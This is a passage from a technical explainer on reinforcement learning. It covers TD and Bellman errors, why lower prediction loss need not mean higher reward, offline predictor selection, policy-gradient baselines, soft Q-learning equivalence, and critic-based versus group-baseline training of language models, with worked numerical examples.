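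Estimating this gradient seems to require two samples of the next state. Gradient-TD methods avoid this by training a second predictor to forecast the average TD error in each state. For linear predictors, one common version of the update is

w ← w + α[δx − γx′h(s)]

where x and x′ are the features of the current and next states, and h(s) is the second predictor's forecast. At X in the divergence example, x is 1, x′ is 2 and the TD error is 8. Once the second predictor has learned to forecast 8, the expression in brackets is 8 − 0.9 × 2 × 8 = −6.4. The parameter w therefore falls from 10 to 9.36, just as it does with the residual-gradient method.

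The two methods differ when outcomes are random. In the example with M and N, when the forecasts equal the true values, the TD error for Right is +2 half the time and −2 the other half. The second predictor learns the average, 0, so the correction becomes zero and the forecasts for M and N stay at 4 and 0.

*On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that gradient-TD methods have stronger convergence guarantees than semi-gradient ones and are well suited to neural networks trained on off-policy data. But it also says that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms use semi-gradients, including deep Q-networks, soft actor-critic and PPO. The extra predictor in gradient-TD methods needs training and a step size, and the correction is unreliable until that predictor has learned. Work on bringing these methods to deep networks continues, for example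 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025).

### Two definitions of the TD error

When forecasts are stored in a table, an update changes a forecast by exactly the step size times the TD error. Dividing the change by the step size therefore gives the same TD error as subtracting the old forecast from the target. When the forecast for Right rose from 0 to 0.9 with a step size of 0.5, both calculations gave 1.8.

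Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that the two calculations can disagree in other predictors. They call the target minus the forecast the explicit TD error, and the movement divided by the step size the implicit TD error:

implicit error = [new Q(s, a) − old Q(s, a)]/α

In the rain example from Sutton's 1988 paper, the successive predictions are Monday's and Tuesday's, and the difference between them is an explicit error. The implicit error compares forecasts for the same situation before and after an update, so it measures how far the update moved the forecast. Rojas and Lee trace both definitions to Sutton's paper, but they find the implicit one in his phrase about successive predictions, which in the rain example describes the explicit one.

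For a linear predictor that learns from one example at a time, the implicit error equals the explicit error multiplied by the sum of the squared features. State Y in the divergence example has a single feature, 2, so the factor is 4. With w = 10, the forecast for Y is 20, the target is 0 and the explicit error is −20. The update lowers w to 6 and the forecast to 12, a change of −8. Dividing this change by the step size of 0.1 gives an implicit error of −80.

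Training on batches adds another difference, because each example's update also changes the forecasts for the others. In a neural network, the size of that change also depends on the nonlinear functions, and Rojas and Lee found no general formula for the gap.

Rojas and Lee measured the gap in two tasks. In the first, a system learned to balance a pendulum using either a linear predictor without batches or a small neural network with batches of 32. In the second, deep Q-networks with 0.4 million or 6.7 million parameters learned the Atari game Breakout. The gap was larger for the neural network in the pendulum task and for the larger network in Breakout, and it shrank as learning converged. Rojas and Lee attribute the larger gaps to greater nonlinearity, but the experiments don't isolate that cause. The pendulum comparison also changed the use of batches, and the two Breakout networks had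 the same number of layers and differed only in width.

The gap matters when an algorithm uses the TD error for something besides training the predictor. Average-reward methods, for example, try to maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted return. They keep a running estimate of that average, subtract it from each reward, and often use the TD error to update it:

new average = old average + step size × TD error

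If the explicit error is larger than the implicit one, the difference enters the estimate of the average. That estimate is part of the next target, so the mistake can feed back into later TD errors and grow. Rojas and Lee point out that the existing convergence proof, which covers only the tabular case, relies on a form of the implicit error. In Breakout, the estimated average could diverge when they used the explicit error. With the implicit error, the estimate was much more stable and scores were significantly higher.

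In Pong, a method that subtracts the average reward but keeps discounting was stable with both the implicit and explicit TD errors, but scored higher with the implicit one. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the implicit error also gave slightly higher rewards in A2C, an actor-critic method that uses the TD error to estimate an action's advantage.

Rojas and Lee tested each of these three uses on only one task. They still always trained the value predictor on the explicit error, so the results don't suggest that the usual loss is wrong. The results also leave open how large the gap can become in deep networks and whether training directly on the implicit error would help.

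## Does a smaller loss mean more reward?

A smaller loss does not reliably mean more reward. The Bellman error and the value error lie between the loss and the reward, and an improvement in one of these four quantities can leave the next one unchanged or make it worse.

| Quantity | What it describes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| TD loss | Squared gap between a forecast and one sampled target | From any recorded step |
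| Bellman error | Gap between a forecast and its average target | Directly, only if nothing is random or the step can be repeated |
| Value error | Gap between a forecast and the true expected return | By running the policy many times from the same point |
| Reward earned | The policy's average return | By running the policy |

The step from TD loss to Bellman error can fail when outcomes are random, because the loss then includes a variance that depends on the forecasts. In the earlier example with M and N, this variance gave a wrong set of values a lower loss than the true ones. For this reason, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, call the squared TD error generally unsuitable for comparing value predictors when transitions are random. Without randomness the variance is zero, but the later steps can still fail.

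### How value errors cancel

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined whether a small Bellman error means accurate values. They considered a predictor that estimates the values of one fixed policy. Let e(s, a) be its value error, the forecast minus the true value. Then

Bellman error at (s, a) = e(s, a) − γ × average of e(s′, a′)

Each forecast in the Bellman error is the true value plus an error. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they cancel with the reward, and the Bellman error is a difference between two value errors. If both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels.

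The table shows this for a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99 and one possible next state after each action. In the rows with random errors, each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low.

| Forecasts | Average value error | Average Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 too high | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 too high or too low at random | 1 | 1 |
| All 100 too high | 100 | 1 |
| 2 too high or too low at random | 2 | 2 |

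In the second row, neighbouring errors have the same sign half the time, which gives a Bellman error of 0.01, and opposite signs the other half, which gives 1.99, so the average is 1. The predictor in the third row has half the Bellman error of the one in the fourth, but 50 times the value error.

In a task that ends, the last forecast is compared with a real reward, so wrong forecasts must produce a nonzero Bellman error at some step. Suppose the predictor in the small task rates Go at 5 and Right at 4.5, while the true best values are 4 and 3.6. The Bellman error for Right is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, although the forecast is 0.9 too high. The Bellman error for Go is 1, because its target is the reward of 4.

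The value error at a state is also the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the policy's future path. On a path of 100 steps with γ = 1, a Bellman error of 0.01 at every step adds up to a value error of 1 at the start, even though the average squared Bellman error is only 0.0001.

Fujimoto and colleagues used these relations to bound the average value error. If B is the average size of the Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy visits, the average size of the value error lies between

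B/(1 + γ) and B/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, the value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. It reaches about 100 when every forecast is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and it can be as low as about 0.5 when the errors alternate in sign from step to step. Two predictors with the same Bellman error can therefore differ in accuracy by a factor of almost 200.

### How missing data hide errors

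These bounds assume that one can check the Bellman error everywhere the policy goes. A finite dataset may lack some of the steps the policy takes, and then even a Bellman error of zero on the dataset guarantees nothing.

Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states in which every reward is 0, so all true values are 0. The dataset contains a single step, from the first state to the second. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the predictor predicts 99 for the first state and 100 for the second. The target for the first state is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the Bellman error on the dataset is zero, but the value error for that state is 99. Any two predictions in the same ratio would also give zero Bellman error. Conversely, if the predictor correctly predicts 0 for the first state but predicts −100 for the second, the Bellman error on the dataset is 99 and the value error for the first state is zero.

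The same problem arises whenever the policy can go from a recorded step to one missing from the data. This is almost unavoidable when a different policy collected the data and actions are continuous numbers, because the exact action the evaluated policy would take next is rarely in the data.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether these problems occur in practice. They used five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and for each one they evaluated a fully trained TD3 policy. They collected off-policy data by adding noise to the policy's actions. At a noise level of 0.2, the robot takes a completely random action 20% of the time, and its other actions include random deviations with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulator and the evaluated policy are both deterministic, so the TD error equals the Bellman error and the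 double-sampling problem can't affect the results.

They compared three ways to train a value predictor:

- **Direct minimisation** is the residual-gradient method, which adjusts the target as well as the forecast.
- **Iterated fitting**, or fitted Q-evaluation, computes targets with a frozen copy of the predictor, fits the forecasts to them and then updates the copy.
- **Monte Carlo** fits the forecasts to observed returns and doesn't use the Bellman equation.

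With a million steps of data collected by the policy itself, directly minimising the Bellman error generally produced the lowest Bellman error of the three methods, and Monte Carlo produced the highest. But direct minimisation typically had the highest value error.

The difference was much larger on off-policy data. The table gives results at noise level 0.2. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is the mean absolute error divided by the average true value, so a value error of 0.12 means 12%.

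| Robot | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Iterated: Bellman error | Iterated: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2,441.75 | 0.12 |
| Hopper | 1.86 | 0.61 | 57.24 | 0.05 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.45 | 147.77 | 0.07 |
| Ant | 1.27 | 0.68 | 984.95 | 0.14 |
| Humanoid | 0.28 | 0.80 | 342.16 | 0.06 |

On HalfCheetah, iterated fitting had about 3,500 times the Bellman error of direct minimisation but about a quarter of the value error. Squaring exaggerates the first ratio, since a few large errors can dominate a mean square, but it doesn't explain why the method with the larger Bellman error had the smaller value error. Raising the noise level from 0.1 to 0.5 on HalfCheetah lowered direct minimisation's Bellman error from 2.02 to 0.09 but raised its value error from 0.36 to 0.50.

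In a smaller experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues separated the effect of cancellation from that of missing data. They trained each method on one complete 1,000-step run of the policy being evaluated, so no relevant step was missing. This table shows both errors for HalfCheetah as mean absolute errors in units of reward.

| Method | Bellman error | Value error | Value error ÷ Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
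| Direct minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 | 56.93 |
| Iterated fitting | 0.76 | 8.89 | 11.72 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1.00 |

The order reversed again. Direct minimisation produced long stretches of forecasts that were wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, and such errors cancel. Across the five robots, the ratio in the last column ranged from 0.72 to 77, so values near both ends of the theoretical range of 0.5 to 100 occur in practice.

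### Why iterated fitting works with a large Bellman error

Fujimoto and colleagues explain that iterated fitting works by repeatedly applying the Bellman operator, not by minimising the Bellman error. The operator replaces each forecast with the expected reward plus the discounted next forecast. When it is applied to every state and action, each round reduces the largest value error to at most γ times its previous size. Progress depends on the targets being more accurate than the current forecasts.

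Fitting value forecasts to targets can work even when data are missing. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the largest value error on the recorded steps is 10. If the forecasts for the next steps are off by less than 11.1, each target is off by less than 10, so fitting the targets exactly reduces the largest error. The network can give reasonable forecasts for next steps that are missing from the data by generalising from similar steps. Minimising the Bellman error directly interferes with this generalisation, because it can change the forecasts for missing steps to whatever makes that error small.

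Iterated fitting therefore depends on the network generalising well during training, when its features are still poor. In the two-state example, if the network keeps predicting a value of 100 for the unrecorded second state, iterated fitting will set the first state's value to 99.

The loss in iterated fitting is no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared predictors trained by iterated fitting, the two had almost the same correlation with value error. Iterated fitting gives better forecasts because of how it updates them, but we can't tell how good they are from its final loss.

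The Bellman error is still a usable training objective on the policy's own data, where its average size puts an upper limit on the average value error. On this data, the correlation between the two errors was between 0.74 and 0.99 across the five robots for predictors trained by direct minimisation. For predictors trained by iterated fitting, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four robots, but only 0.11 on Humanoid. On data with noise level 0.1, the correlation for direct minimisation was negative on all five robots, so predictors with a lower Bellman error tended to have less accurate values.

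### Better forecasts can lead to worse choices

These experiments evaluated fixed policies, so they don't show how the errors affect reward. Singh and Yee's bound limits how much reward can be lost when value errors are small in every state, but it doesn't guarantee that every reduction in error improves the choice of action.

Suppose the predictor in the small task gives Left a value of −1 and Right a value of 1.6. Both predictions are 2 too low, and the system correctly goes Right. After an update, the predictions are 2.3 for Left and 2.2 for Right. The errors have shrunk to 1.3 and 1.4, but the system now goes Left, and its return falls from 3.6 to 1.

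*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes this as a side effect of choosing actions by comparing forecasts, and gives it as one reason a deep Q-network's scores fluctuate during training. Another is that the network can forget what it learned earlier. A network can play badly even after tens of millions of steps, although new users often expect scores to improve fairly steadily with more training.

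### Why the loss can rise while play improves

In supervised learning, a rising training loss usually means something has gone wrong. In a deep Q-network, it can have at least three harmless causes.

First, better play or exploration can take the system to new states, where its forecasts are still poor. If the system in the small task always goes Left and correctly rates Left at 1, its loss is zero. If it has rated Go at 0, the squared error at M is 16 the first time it tries Right and then Go. The loss jumps because the system has found the reward that will raise its return from 1 to 3.6.

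Second, values grow as the policy improves, and errors tend to grow with them. A forecast that is 10% too low has a squared error of 0.01 if the true value is 1, and a squared error of 1 if the true value is 10.

Third, the targets change whenever the system updates the frozen copy. Suppose the copy rates Go at 2, so the target for Right is 1.8. The current network has learned to match that target exactly, and has also learned that Go is worth 4. When the system updates the copy, the target for Right rises to 3.6 and the squared error for Right jumps from 0 to 3.24, even though no forecast has become less accurate.

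*NormGym* (2026) trained deep Q-networks to reach goals on a grid while following unstated social rules. It controlled for the first cause by measuring the loss on the same set of transitions throughout each run. New states therefore can't affect the loss curve, but the targets still change when the frozen copy is updated. *NormGym* recommends reading changes in loss alongside the average forecast, because the loss can rise when the size of the values changes.

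A network can have a smaller loss and still play worse. In *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, Wang and Ueda (2021) trained networks on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders with the usual deep Q-network loss and with the residual-gradient method, keeping the other settings the same. The residual-gradient method had a much smaller loss but hardly learned to play, while the deep Q-network learned both games. This comparison is between two methods, so it doesn't show how the loss of a single network changes as its play improves.

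Wang and Ueda give two explanations. First, the residual-gradient method passes information back slowly. On a path of N steps without randomness, its learning time grows in proportion to N², compared with N for Q-learning. Second, when the method raises the current forecast, it also lowers the next one, as it did with Go in the earlier example. The action whose forecast was lowered may then no longer look best in its state, so the system can switch to a worse action just after finding an unexpected reward.

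A rising loss can also mean that training is failing. When Wang and Ueda randomly discarded half of the recorded steps in Space Invaders, the deep Q-network diverged. They proposed a loss that takes the larger of the deep Q-network's squared error and the squared error computed without a frozen copy of the network. If training minimises this loss on a fixed dataset, updating the copy can't increase the loss. The new method learned stably from the reduced data and did about as well as the ordinary deep Q-network did on the full data.

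### Checking the loss on held-out data

Researchers detect overfitting in supervised learning by measuring the loss on examples not used for training. They can do the same with TD error, although the targets still come from the predictor.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, trained actor-critic systems on simulated robot tasks and varied the width of the critic and the batch size (the number of examples in each update). On a humanoid crawling task, larger batches generally lowered the TD error on the training data. But in the small networks, the error on held-out data stopped falling or rose as batches grew. Larger networks could use larger batches before this happened.

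Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor targets rather than ordinary overfitting, which affects large networks more. A small network can't adjust its forecasts for different situations independently, so fitting some targets closely disturbs other forecasts, including those used in later targets. To test this, they trained a second critic only to match the first one's targets. Even a much larger second critic had a high held-out error when the first was small, whereas a smaller one could match a large critic's targets quite well.

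Held-out TD error can still be useful for diagnosis. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023) studied systems that fail when they make many updates for each new piece of data. In a simulated swimming task, high held-out TD error tended to accompany failure and indicated it more reliably than bias in the value estimates did. Most other tasks with the same problem showed the same pattern. This is consistent with the results of Fujimoto and colleagues, who also found that the error is more informative within one training method than across methods.

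### What practitioners monitor instead

The most direct check is to run the policy in separate test episodes and measure how well it does. Because scores fluctuate, *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* recommends saving the parameters that scored best in testing, as Mnih and colleagues did. The best score may be partly luck, so a fair final result needs new episodes. *NormGym* tested its networks at five points during training, but reported results for the last version and didn't use the final tests to choose between versions.

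The return can also rise during training without a matching improvement at the task. In *NormGym*, the reward was 10 for reaching a goal, −0.1 for each step, −5 for a collision and −20 for breaking a rule. The return rose from large negative values to averages of −25.4 and −20.8 for two types of network. A system that did nothing for all 200 steps of an episode would get −20. In the final tests on the familiar layout, the networks waited on about 55% of steps and scored 10.7% and 16.0% for reaching their goals. Networks trained without the penalties scored 100% and 98.3%, although they rarely completed the task without breaking a rule. Much of the rise in return could therefore have come from avoiding penalties, which is why *NormGym* also measures task success and rule-breaking.

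*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* tracks the critic's average forecast over the states visited in each batch of actor-critic training. A gradual rise can mean that the system is reaching states with higher expected returns. But high forecasts alone don't show that the system completes its tasks, so the paper recommends reading them alongside measures such as the solve rate. The paper also tracks the size of the gradient, because a stable size suggests that learning is going smoothly.

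Some researchers still use the loss to decide when to stop training. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) treated a large TD error as a sign of overfitting and stopped training around the 50th pass through the data, where the error was lowest. It also monitored the average forecast to detect overestimation. Given the results above, the policy may not be best when the TD error is lowest.

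### Choosing between predictors without running the policy

In fields such as medicine, testing a policy by running it may be too dangerous or expensive, so researchers have to choose between trained systems using only recorded data. In supervised learning they would pick the system with the lowest held-out loss, but here the true values are unknown, and the TD loss is a poor substitute for the error in predicting them.

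*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reviews mixed evidence. Tang and Wiens found that choosing the predictor with the smallest TD error performed poorly. Paine and colleagues also found TD errors ineffective, but got good results by estimating each policy's return with iterated fitting. The paper shows that selection by Bellman error generally needs stricter conditions than selection by estimated return, but has the practical advantage that researchers can tune it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out different parts of the data.

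Estimating the Bellman error properly requires a second predictor that learns the average target. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that choosing the type of this second predictor is another selection problem. Still, in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) developed a more accurate estimator and selected well on several tasks with discrete actions, including Atari games. They argue that earlier researchers gave up on Bellman errors too soon, and identify conditions under which the approach works well.

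Newer methods avoid the second predictor by not squaring the TD error. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply each candidate's TD errors by the forecasts of every candidate in turn and average each set of products. A candidate's score is the largest of its averages, ignoring sign, and they select the candidate with the lowest score. Positive and negative errors due to chance cancel out in the averages.

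The example with M and N shows the difference. One candidate has the true values (2 for Right, 4 for M and 0 for N), and the other has wrong values (2 for Right, 3 for M and 1 for N).

| Candidate | Total squared TD error | Score in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong values | 2 | 2 |

For the true values, the TD errors on Right are +2 and −2 equally often. Both candidates' forecasts for Right are 2, so the products of error and forecast cancel on average. For the wrong values, the forecast for M is always 1 too low. Multiplying that error by the true candidate's forecast of 4 gives a product of size 4 in half of the episodes, or 2 on average. Nothing cancels it, because the true candidate's forecast for N is 0.

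Liu and colleagues tested their method on the simulated robot Hopper, using 3,200 recorded steps and 15 candidates from simulators with different gravity or noise. Their method performed well across the environments, while some others did better in particular cases but failed badly when the true environment changed. An older method designed to avoid the bias of squaring performed mostly the same as squared TD error, possibly because it had too little data to work as intended.

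The guarantee for this tournament weakens when candidates are very similar. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore multiply the TD errors by the difference between two candidates' forecasts. If the other candidate is correct, this difference equals the first candidate's value error. For the wrong values above, the difference and the TD error (forecast minus target) are both −1 at M and +1 at N, so both products are positive and add up. The method also subtracts a penalty based on the size of the difference, in case no candidate is exactly right. On Hopper, the method was often more accurate than the tournament of Liu and colleagues, and on a second benchmark it was about as good.

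Its guarantee still depends on how well the recorded data match the policy being evaluated. Reweighting the data towards the states and actions the policy would visit allows weaker assumptions, but requires estimating the weights first. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) has a similar difficulty in choosing how to combine one-step and two-step errors. The best combination varies between environments, and identifying it would require the value error, which isn't available from recorded data. The paper tests two substitutes that use only observable quantities. One judges all candidates by the same one-step and two-step conditions, instead of judging each by its own standard.

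## What do methods that maximise reward directly do differently?

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, so it doesn't rely on lower prediction error leading to better choices. Its main problem is the noise in sampled returns. A value predictor can reduce that noise, which is why many of these methods still train one.

### A gradient that needs no formula for the environment

Suppose the policy's probabilities depend on parameters θ. Each possible path through an episode has a probability P, which is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows them. The expected return J is the sum of P × G over all paths, where G is the return of a path. Its slope is

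∇J = Σ G ∇P

There are usually far too many paths to add up. Running episodes doesn't help yet either, because this sum isn't an average over paths. But the slope of log P is ∇P/P, so ∇P equals P ∇log P, and

∇J = Σ P × G ∇log P = average of G ∇log P

The system can estimate that average from sampled episodes. The logarithm also turns the product P into a sum of separate terms, some for the policy and some for the environment. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their slope is zero and they drop out:

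∇J = average of G × Σ ∇log π(a|s)

The inner sum runs over the actions in the episode. The return appears only as a number that multiplies the policy's slope, so the method needs no formula for the reward. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

Suppose the system in the small task always chooses Go at M, so Right returns 3.6 and Left returns 1. At S, a single parameter h, the preference for Right, sets the probability of Right to 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). At h = 0, both actions have a probability of 0.5. The slope of log π is then 0.5 for Right and −0.5 for Left, so an episode gives one of two gradients:

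- Right: 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.8
- Left: 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5

Their average is 0.65, which is the true slope of the expected return, but half of the episodes move the policy in the wrong direction. With a step size of 0.1, an episode that goes Left lowers the probability of Right from 50% to about 49% because its return was positive.

### The value predictor as a baseline

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. The average return at S is 2.3, so the gradients become

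- Right: (3.6 − 2.3) × 0.5 = 0.65
- Left: (1 − 2.3) × (−0.5) = 0.65

The mean is unchanged, but every episode now gives exactly the right gradient. Going Left returned less than expected, so the update makes Left less likely.

Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the mean gradient. The average of b ∇log π is b times the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities, which is zero because they always add up to 1. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action chosen, even a badly wrong one. A baseline of 5 gives gradients of −0.7 and 2, which vary more than they would without a baseline but still average 0.65.

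Subtracting the average helps most when all returns share a large offset. If both returns were 100 higher, the gradients without a baseline would be 51.8 and −50.5, and the system would need about 2,000 times as many episodes to estimate the slope as precisely as before. With the average subtracted, both gradients would still be 0.65.

But the average return isn't always the best baseline. If the system goes Right 90% of the time, its average return is 3.34, and subtracting this raises the variance of the gradient to 0.39, from 0.14 with no baseline. A baseline of 1.26 would remove the variance. The average is still the usual choice because a critic can learn it by ordinary regression.

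The critic's errors matter more with bootstrapping, where its forecast replaces part of the return. Suppose the critic rates M at 1 instead of 4. The system then uses that forecast to estimate the return of Right as 0.9 instead of 3.6. Without a baseline, the gradients are 0.45 and −0.5, which average −0.025, so training slowly moves the policy towards Left. More episodes can't correct this, because the average itself is wrong.

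### A loss that does not measure performance

Machine-learning software usually minimises a loss, so programmers turn the policy gradient into one:

loss = −(return − baseline) × log π(a|s)

The slope of the loss at the current parameters is the policy gradient with the sign reversed, so a small step down that slope raises the expected return. The value of the loss doesn't measure the expected return. At h = 0, the average loss is 1.59 without a baseline and 0 with a baseline of 2.3, although the policy and the average gradient are the same in both cases.

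The loss can also rise as the policy improves. If both returns were 10 lower, the average loss without a baseline would rise from −5.3 when the system goes Right half the time to −0.5 when it goes Right 99% of the time. And if the system went Left in a recorded episode and did worse than the baseline, the loss on that episode falls without limit as the probability of Left approaches zero.

PPO guards against this when it makes several updates on the same data. Its objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes once that ratio leaves a set range. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, raising the probability of an action that did well from 50% to 60% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the system collects new data. At the start of each update, every ratio is 1, so the objective equals the average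 advantage in the batch. Many implementations shift the advantages to average zero, which makes the objective start at 0 however well the system performs.

To see whether a policy-gradient system is improving, one has to look at the returns.

### Maximising value against minimising the Bellman error

*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) compares the two goals by training the same kind of policy in two ways that differ only in what they optimise. One maximises the policy's average value. The other minimises a Bellman error calculated from the policy's true values. This error is how much the system could gain in each state by taking the best action once and then returning to its policy.

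These goals can conflict, as the small task shows. Suppose the system chooses by coin toss at both S and M. S is then worth 1.4 and going Right from S is worth 1.8, so the Bellman error at S is 0.4. If the system instead always chooses Go at M but still tosses a coin at S, S is worth 2.3 and going Right is worth 3.6. This change raises the value of S by 0.9, but it also raises the Bellman error there by 0.9, to 1.3.

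Geist and colleagues compared minimising the Bellman error with maximising value on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 30 states and 4 actions. Each action could lead to two next states, a tenth of the states gave rewards, and γ was 0.99. Both methods ran for 1,000 iterations with exact gradients. When training weighted all states equally, both improved the policies, but maximising value improved them more. Policies trained to maximise value sometimes came closer to optimal while their Bellman error rose.

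Much of the gap came from how the methods weighted states. When both weighted states by how often an optimal policy visits them, they did about equally well, but nobody knows these weights before solving the problem.

Another test used 100 new problems and measured only the return from one starting state. Geist and colleagues gradually moved the training weights from the states the optimal policy visits towards the starting state. This had no effect on the method that maximised value. The method that minimised Bellman error got much worse, until it barely improved on the initial policy, although it still reached a lower Bellman error than the first method throughout.

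Suppose the system in the small task always chooses Left at S and Stop at M. If training considers only S, the Bellman error is zero, because going Right once and then stopping returns 0, less than the 1 for Left. The error at M is 4, but training gives M no weight. A measure based on value still shows that the policy is poor, because the value of S is 1 instead of 3.6.

The test leaves out much of what makes value-based methods attractive. Using exact gradients is like having unlimited episodes, so noisy returns didn't hinder value maximisation, and reusing old data had no benefit. The Bellman error was calculated from a policy's true values, which a deep Q-network doesn't have. Geist and colleagues also didn't test repeated fitting to frozen targets. Their results show that the Bellman error is a poor goal for a policy even when calculated exactly, but not that policy gradients learn more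 than Q-learning from the same experience.

### When Q-learning is a policy gradient

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) proved in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that a version of Q-learning is exactly equivalent to a policy-gradient method. They wanted to explain why Q-learning often works well even though its value estimates are very inaccurate.

The equivalence applies when the system gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is a temperature τ times the policy's entropy, which measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely. For this goal, the best policy chooses actions with probabilities

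π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

With τ = 1 and values of 3.6 and 1, the system goes Right 93% of the time. As τ approaches zero, the choice becomes greedy. Soft Q-learning trains Q by reducing a squared error, chooses actions by this formula, and includes the bonus in the values of later states.

In a one-step version of S with τ = 1, Right gives a reward of 3.6 and Left gives a reward of 1. If both estimates are equal, the system takes each action half the time, so each estimate moves on average by half its error times the step size.

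| Both estimates start at | Average change in Right | Average change in Left | Policy-gradient part | Part common to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | +0.65 | −0.65 | +0.65 and −0.65 | 0 |
| 0 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.65 and −0.65 | +1.15 |

The changes are per unit of step size. The policy-gradient part is the slope of the expected reward plus the bonus with respect to the two estimates. The bonus's slope is zero here because the bonus is at its maximum when the actions are equally likely. The common part raises both estimates equally, so it corrects the predicted value of S without changing the choice.

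More generally, the average soft Q-learning update equals τ times the policy gradient, plus a step that reduces the error in the state's estimated value. So reducing prediction error also moves the policy towards higher reward, as long as the data come from the current policy and the system chooses actions by the formula above. A deep Q-network meets neither condition, because it trains on old data and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

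*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument that is rigorous for one-step tasks and heuristic for longer ones. In experiments on Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found that versions of both methods with the entropy bonus did as well as the standard versions or slightly better. They also built a Q-learning method without a target network whose learning closely matched that of A3C, an actor-critic method.

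### Training language models without a critic

For a language model, each action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step because the division changes how much weight different prompts receive.

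Using the group average instead of a critic avoids the critic's errors. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the correct steps of a wrong answer. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The system also has to generate several answers per prompt and wait for the slowest.

A critic estimates the chance of success after every token, so it can give different advantages to different parts of one answer. But early attempts to train critics on long answers often failed. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition. Ordinary PPO, which uses a critic, scored 5, compared with 47 for GRPO and 50 for its successor DAPO, neither of which uses one. VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, which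 raised the score to 60. The table shows the score after removing each change in turn.

| Change removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Training the critic before the policy | 11 |
| Training the critic on full returns | 33 |
| Relying less on the critic's forecasts in longer answers | 45 |
| More room to raise the probability of rare tokens | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
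| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers per prompt | 55 |

The first three changes after "None" concern the critic. PPO's critic started as a copy of a reward model trained to score finished answers, so its forecasts for unfinished answers were biased. Bootstrapping made this bias hard to correct. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the target for a token 100 places before the end. Nearly all of that target comes from the critic's own later forecasts.

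VAPO's lead over DAPO doesn't show exactly how much a critic adds, because VAPO also uses an imitation term that doesn't depend on a critic. Even without that term, VAPO scored 54. It also generated 16 answers per prompt, so it didn't reduce sampling. However, the large improvement from fixing the critic's training does show that PPO's score of 5 came from how it trained its critic.

### One answer per prompt

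Later methods use the critic to learn from a single answer. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAO for tasks in which a model takes many steps and some attempts last far longer than others. SAO trains on each attempt as soon as it finishes. It updates the critic twice for every policy update and freezes some of the critic's layers to keep training stable.

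On a 30-billion-parameter model, SAO beat an improved version of GRPO by about four percentage points on each of four mathematics benchmarks, for example 97.3% to 93.5% on AIME 2025. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it scored 29.8% to GRPO's 27.0%. Replacing the critic with an average of recent rewards for the same prompt lowered the AIME score to 79.8%. Hou and colleagues also report using SAO to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

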